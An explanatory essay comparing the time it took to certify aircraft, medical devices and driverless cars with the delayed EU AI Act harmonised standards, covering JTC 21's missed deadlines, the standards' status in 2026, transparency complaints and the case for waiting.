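Certification of AI seems less slow when compared with aviation and medicine, even though the FRONTIER Act may lapse without a vote and the EU has postponed most of its duties for high-risk AI until at least December 2027. People had been flying aeroplanes for more than twenty years before the United States certified one, and American hospitals used X-ray machines for about eighty years before Congress let a regulator demand evidence that a new medical device was safe.

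### Choosing a starting date

Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the Department of Commerce issued its first certificate for a type of aircraft in March 1927. In Britain, passenger aircraft needed a certificate of airworthiness from 1919, the year the country's first daily international air service began. The FDA gained the power to require approval of medical devices before sale through the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The length of each delay depends heavily on where one starts counting:

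| Field | Starting point | Compulsory assessment | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, Britain | First daily international service, 1919 | 1919 | 0 |
| Aircraft, US | First powered flight, 1903 | 1927 | 24 |
| Aircraft, US | First scheduled airline, 1914 | 1927 | 13 |
| Medical devices, US | First medical X-rays, 1896 | 1976 | 80 |
| Medical devices, US | First implanted pacemaker, 1958 | 1976 | 18 |
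| AI for listed uses, EU | First neural network in an approved medical device, 1995 | 2027 | 32 |
| AI for listed uses, EU | Start of the deep learning boom, 2012 | 2027 | 15 |
| AI for listed uses, EU | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2027 | 5 |

The AI rows end when the AI Act's duties for uses such as hiring begin. Most makers will still assess their own systems after that date, so counting only independent assessment would exclude most of these systems.

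AI will have taken longer than pacemakers did if we count from 1995, but less time than everything in the table except British airliners if we count from the release of ChatGPT. A fairer starting point is probably when many people came to depend on a product they could not check. For hiring programs this was some time in the 2010s, but nobody can date it exactly because employers seldom told applicants about them. That gives a delay of roughly 10 to 15 years, about the same as for American airlines, so by this measure the law has not been slow. The rules may still be further behind after the same number of years, because models went from labelling photographs in 2012 to working as agents inside companies by 2026.

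Software standards have usually come a decade or more after the software. Boeing 747s carried digital navigation computers from 1970, 11 years before RTCA produced the first DO-178. Doctors made the first computed tomography scan of a patient in 1971, 35 years before IEC 62304. The AI Act's first harmonised standard came 14 years after the deep learning boom began, but it covers quality management. ED-324, the nearest equivalent of DO-178 for learned models, is still a draft.

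### Products that already needed approval

In 1995 the FDA approved PAPNET, which used a neural network to re-examine cervical smears that laboratory staff had passed as normal. No American law dealt with neural networks, but PAPNET was a medical device, so its maker had to submit evidence to the FDA, and the FDA had to make a decision. The FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018, and its list of AI-enabled devices now has more than 1,600 entries. Companies selling hiring programs in 1995 or 2018 had no equivalent agency to apply to for approval.

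Aviation fits this pattern less well. Aircraft have needed approval for a century, yet no learned system appears to have been certified for a safety-critical job on a civil aircraft. The FDA already knew how to judge a trial like IDx-DR's, but aviation authorities have no accepted way to check whether a neural network meets their strictest limits on failure rates. Where approval was compulsory, AI could therefore get it quickly only if developers could supply evidence of a kind the regulator already understood.

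### The EU's missing standards

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the EU modelled its AI rules on product safety law and left the details to harmonised standards. The EU could instead have followed its data protection law, which does not depend on technical standards. Companies were supposed to have the harmonised standards well before their duties began.

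In June 2021 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a committee, JTC 21, to write the standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for them, from risk management and data quality to logging and cybersecurity. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which would have left companies about 15 months to apply them. The committee missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament.

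Two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The European Commission says they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The committee was also under strain. In March 2025 it produced a health and safety paper with tips for experts stressed by heavy workloads, the European Trade Union Confederation reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025).

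The logging standard, for example, took more than two years to reach a formal enquiry. Work on it began on 20 March 2024, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. An early version covered logging, transparency and human oversight in one part. *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, from the Serbian standards institute ISS, records that a comment period on that version closed that November. The committee later split the material into three parts. The logging part went to national standards bodies for formal enquiry in May 2026, according to the cover of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

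The difficulty of the subject probably accounts for some of this time. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A committee can meet these conditions fairly easily when it specifies what a log must contain, but writing a reproducible test of whether instructions are clear to a recruiter is much harder. The Commission's reviewers had found words such as "appropriate" and "accessible" in IEEE 7001 too vague.

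Other questions are political. A standard for hiring programs might have to specify how much less accurate a program may be for women than for men, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, argued that the Act and its standards would probably leave such questions unanswered.

The Commission also decided against adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, which might have saved time. ISO standards generally treat risk as something that affects an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission considered this difference fundamental and asked for a new standard. This seems right, because a supplier could manage the risks to its own business well while its program treated carers unfairly.

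### From missed deadlines to new dates

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up work on standards for the AI Act. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the measures allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a favourable enquiry vote, and aimed to deliver the main standards by the end of 2026. The Commission was still pressing for the "long-overdue standards" at a later meeting, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

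ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the duties for high-risk systems only when standards and other support were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Duties for listed uses, such as hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028. Fixed dates are probably better, since companies that help to write the standards would otherwise have had a reason to finish them late. But the duties may still begin before the standards are ready, as nearly happened in 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

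The European Union attributed the extra burden on companies to late standards and to late arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment in the member states. The amendment deals with the second problem partly by letting organisations apply through a single procedure to become notified bodies under several laws. It also requires the Commission to request combined standards, so that the maker of an AI medical device could follow one set for both the AI and medical device laws. Combined standards should eventually save companies work, but writing them gives the same standards bodies another task.

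CEN and CENELEC adopted the first of the harmonised standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. Its reference in the Official Journal gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and the Commission announced this on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The others were still in development that month. The list below follows a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), updated for October; "pr" marks a draft:

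| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Document | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | Drafts |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
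| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The supplier of a hiring program therefore has a standard to follow for how it runs its company, but none for what its program must log or explain. It can comply without standards, but it must then decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is and defend that decision if an authority disagrees. If the remaining standards appeared in mid-2027, the supplier would have about six months to apply them.

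The Commission could write common specifications instead, but in February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance. By October 2026 it had not requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to the Code of Practice. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has also proposed a new regulation for European standardisation as a whole.

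### Who writes the standards

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not see who was writing these standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working papers. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the work.

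The complaint relied on two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it held that the public interest in free access to the law required the Commission to disclose certain harmonised standards it had withheld. The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. It added that it had no record of the experts' affiliations, and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for, unless the official minutes already do so.

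This position is legally coherent but unsatisfactory for the people the standards will affect. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, only a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it. Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has settled most of the standard's structure, and a reader who does not know which companies proposed a clause may not think to question it.

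The Commission also rejected the charge that industry dominates, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The public cannot check the results because they are on a platform that requires a login, and a count of members does not show who has time to draft. The trade union confederation receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in every field, whereas a large technology company can assign several engineers to AI standards alone. The Commission is more convincing when it says that technical specifications need industry expertise, since people who had never built a logging system would probably write a useless standard for one.

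In May 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that important issues remained, according to her office's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She closed the inquiry on 25 November. Her decision, summarised in her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of finished standards and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open, a request her office announced on 27 November.

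More openness need not cause more delay. Publishing a list of affiliations and the minutes of meetings would take a few hours a month, but inviting comments on every working draft would take much longer because somebody would have to answer them.

### Driverless cars

Cars are an intermediate case between aircraft and hiring programs, because countries regulate them in opposite ways. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Since 1966, federal law has required them to declare that each vehicle meets safety standards for parts such as brakes and, later, airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale, but it tests some afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. None of its standards covers how well a computer drives.

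Individual states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. In California a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy them, and from another agency to carry paying passengers. In October 2023 a car driven by a person knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's permits, partly on the grounds that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said the video Cruise first showed officials left out the dragging, which Cruise disputed. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

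California acted more narrowly against Waymo in November 2026. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but left them on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The state could in effect shrink the cars' operational design domain without taking a position on their overall safety. But it acted after the failure, and nobody had required Waymo to show beforehand that its cars could recognise a closed freeway.

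In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, applies this method to a narrow form of automated driving, in which a car keeps to its lane on a motorway. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour, and later 130. The car must not cause collisions that a competent and careful human driver would have prevented, and it must record when the system was in control so that investigators can check. Germany approved the first such system, from Mercedes-Benz, in December 2021.

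A UN working party approved a much wider draft regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026. Makers would have to present a safety case, pass an audit of their safety management, go through tests and report how the cars perform in service. The final vote was due in June, and a regulation adopted then could not take effect before about January 2027. The EU already allows authorities to approve fully driverless vehicles, but only up to 1,500 a year of each type.

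Members of the public in Phoenix could hail a Waymo with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, before the first UN rule took effect. Self-certification brought driverless taxis years earlier and produced millions of miles of evidence that no test track could supply, but it also involved the people of Phoenix and San Francisco in the testing whether they wanted to take part or not. California's permits are a reasonable compromise because they let a company collect data and let an official stop the company. They would be better still if the state specified in advance which situations a car must handle before it may use a freeway.

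### Explanations for the delay

Visible accidents help explain why aviation and medicine acquired regulators. In the early 1970s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many thousands of American women and killed several, and Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 partly in response. By contrast, someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program usually never finds out. Even visible accidents do not always lead to binding rules. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. It asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies testing such cars, but NHTSA kept the reports voluntary.

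When a regulator can refuse approval, a company has to supply any missing evidence before it can proceed. Anthropic faced no such regulator, so METR could call its evidence inadequate without Anthropic having to change anything. Waymo is a partial exception, since it compiled its comparison with human drivers although no federal agency could have demanded it before letting the cars drive. Waymo needs the trust of passengers and city councils, who would notice a crash, whereas the supplier of a hiring program needs only the trust of employers, who rarely hear about the good applicants they missed.

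Companies sometimes want certification. In the 1920s, leaders of the American aviation industry campaigned for federal regulation because they believed nervous passengers would otherwise stay away. IEEE 7001, by contrast, took five years to write, but no one then published an assessment of a real product against it, because no buyer or law required one. A lack of incentives explains the EU's delay less well, because the presumption of compliance gave companies good reason to want the standards.

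A shortage of assessors has delayed certification in medicine. The EU's Medical Device Regulation required new certificates for thousands of older products, and there were too few notified bodies to issue them. In 2023 the EU gave makers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, which is almost the same period as for AI. The EU also postponed the duties of suppliers of hiring programs, but these suppliers assess themselves, so a shortage of assessors cannot explain that part of the AI delay.

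Drafting by consensus looks like a better explanation for the delay in Europe. Independent experts working without that requirement wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in less than a year, though it carries less legal weight. But consensus cannot be the whole explanation, because the same standards bodies moved faster on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products. The Commission requested standards for that act in February 2025, and the first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took 21 months, compared with 38 for EN 18286. Security engineers could build on decades of earlier standards, whereas JTC 21 had to decide what good practice was while writing it down.

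Slow revision does less harm when a standard specifies results rather than techniques, as DO-178B did. It stayed in force for 19 years while programming changed a great deal.

Political choices account for the rest of the delay, and perhaps for the largest part of it. Congress chose self-certification for cars and premarket approval for risky medical devices. European politicians wanted the standards on time and set two deadlines. The standards were late largely because those politicians had asked a technical committee to resolve questions about fairness and acceptable error, on which engineers had few settled answers. Before the standards, hiring programs went unregulated mainly because their harm was hard to see and no authority had the power to refuse them.

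### Whether waiting is sensible

The argument for waiting is that early rules can lock in the wrong requirements. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change while it is new and nobody knows what harm it will do, and that by the time people know, changing it is expensive. A chatbot standard finished in 2021 would have come before ChatGPT, and a standard for explanations might have required heatmaps for every image model before anyone had tested whether heatmaps help doctors. A poor certificate can be worse than none if buyers trust it and stop doing their own checks. Companies can also fairly complain when the law penalises them for breaking requirements that nobody has yet defined.

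The effect of delay depends on whether people can use the product in the meantime. An uncertified traffic detector stays out of the cockpit, so delay prevents crashes it might cause but allows those it might have prevented. Waymo's record suggests that the harm from delay can be large. Human drivers would be expected to have about 208 injuries over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. If the company's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes applied equally to those injuries, a rule that kept its cars off the road until a standard was ready would have led to about 170 more injuries. This estimate is crude, but supporters of approval before use need to account for it.

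A hiring program, by contrast, stays on sale whether or not the standards are ready, so postponing the rules delays the evidence without protecting anyone from the program. Any program already on the market in December 2027 is also exempt until its design changes significantly. If suppliers released ten new programs a month, the 16-month postponement would exempt 160 that would otherwise have had to comply. Exempt systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick, but a private employer could go on using an exempt program indefinitely, and its supplier would have a reason to avoid improving it.

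The argument for waiting is stronger for detailed technical thresholds than for record-keeping. The 1926 Act had officials license American aircraft and investigate accidents decades before engineers worked out a permitted probability for each kind of failure, and the investigations helped officials learn what the rules should say. The EU could similarly have postponed the accuracy requirements and kept the original date for logs. The AI Act already describes in general terms what a log has to help people identify, and a supplier can record which applicants its program ranked, and why, before a committee agrees on how accurate the rankings must be.
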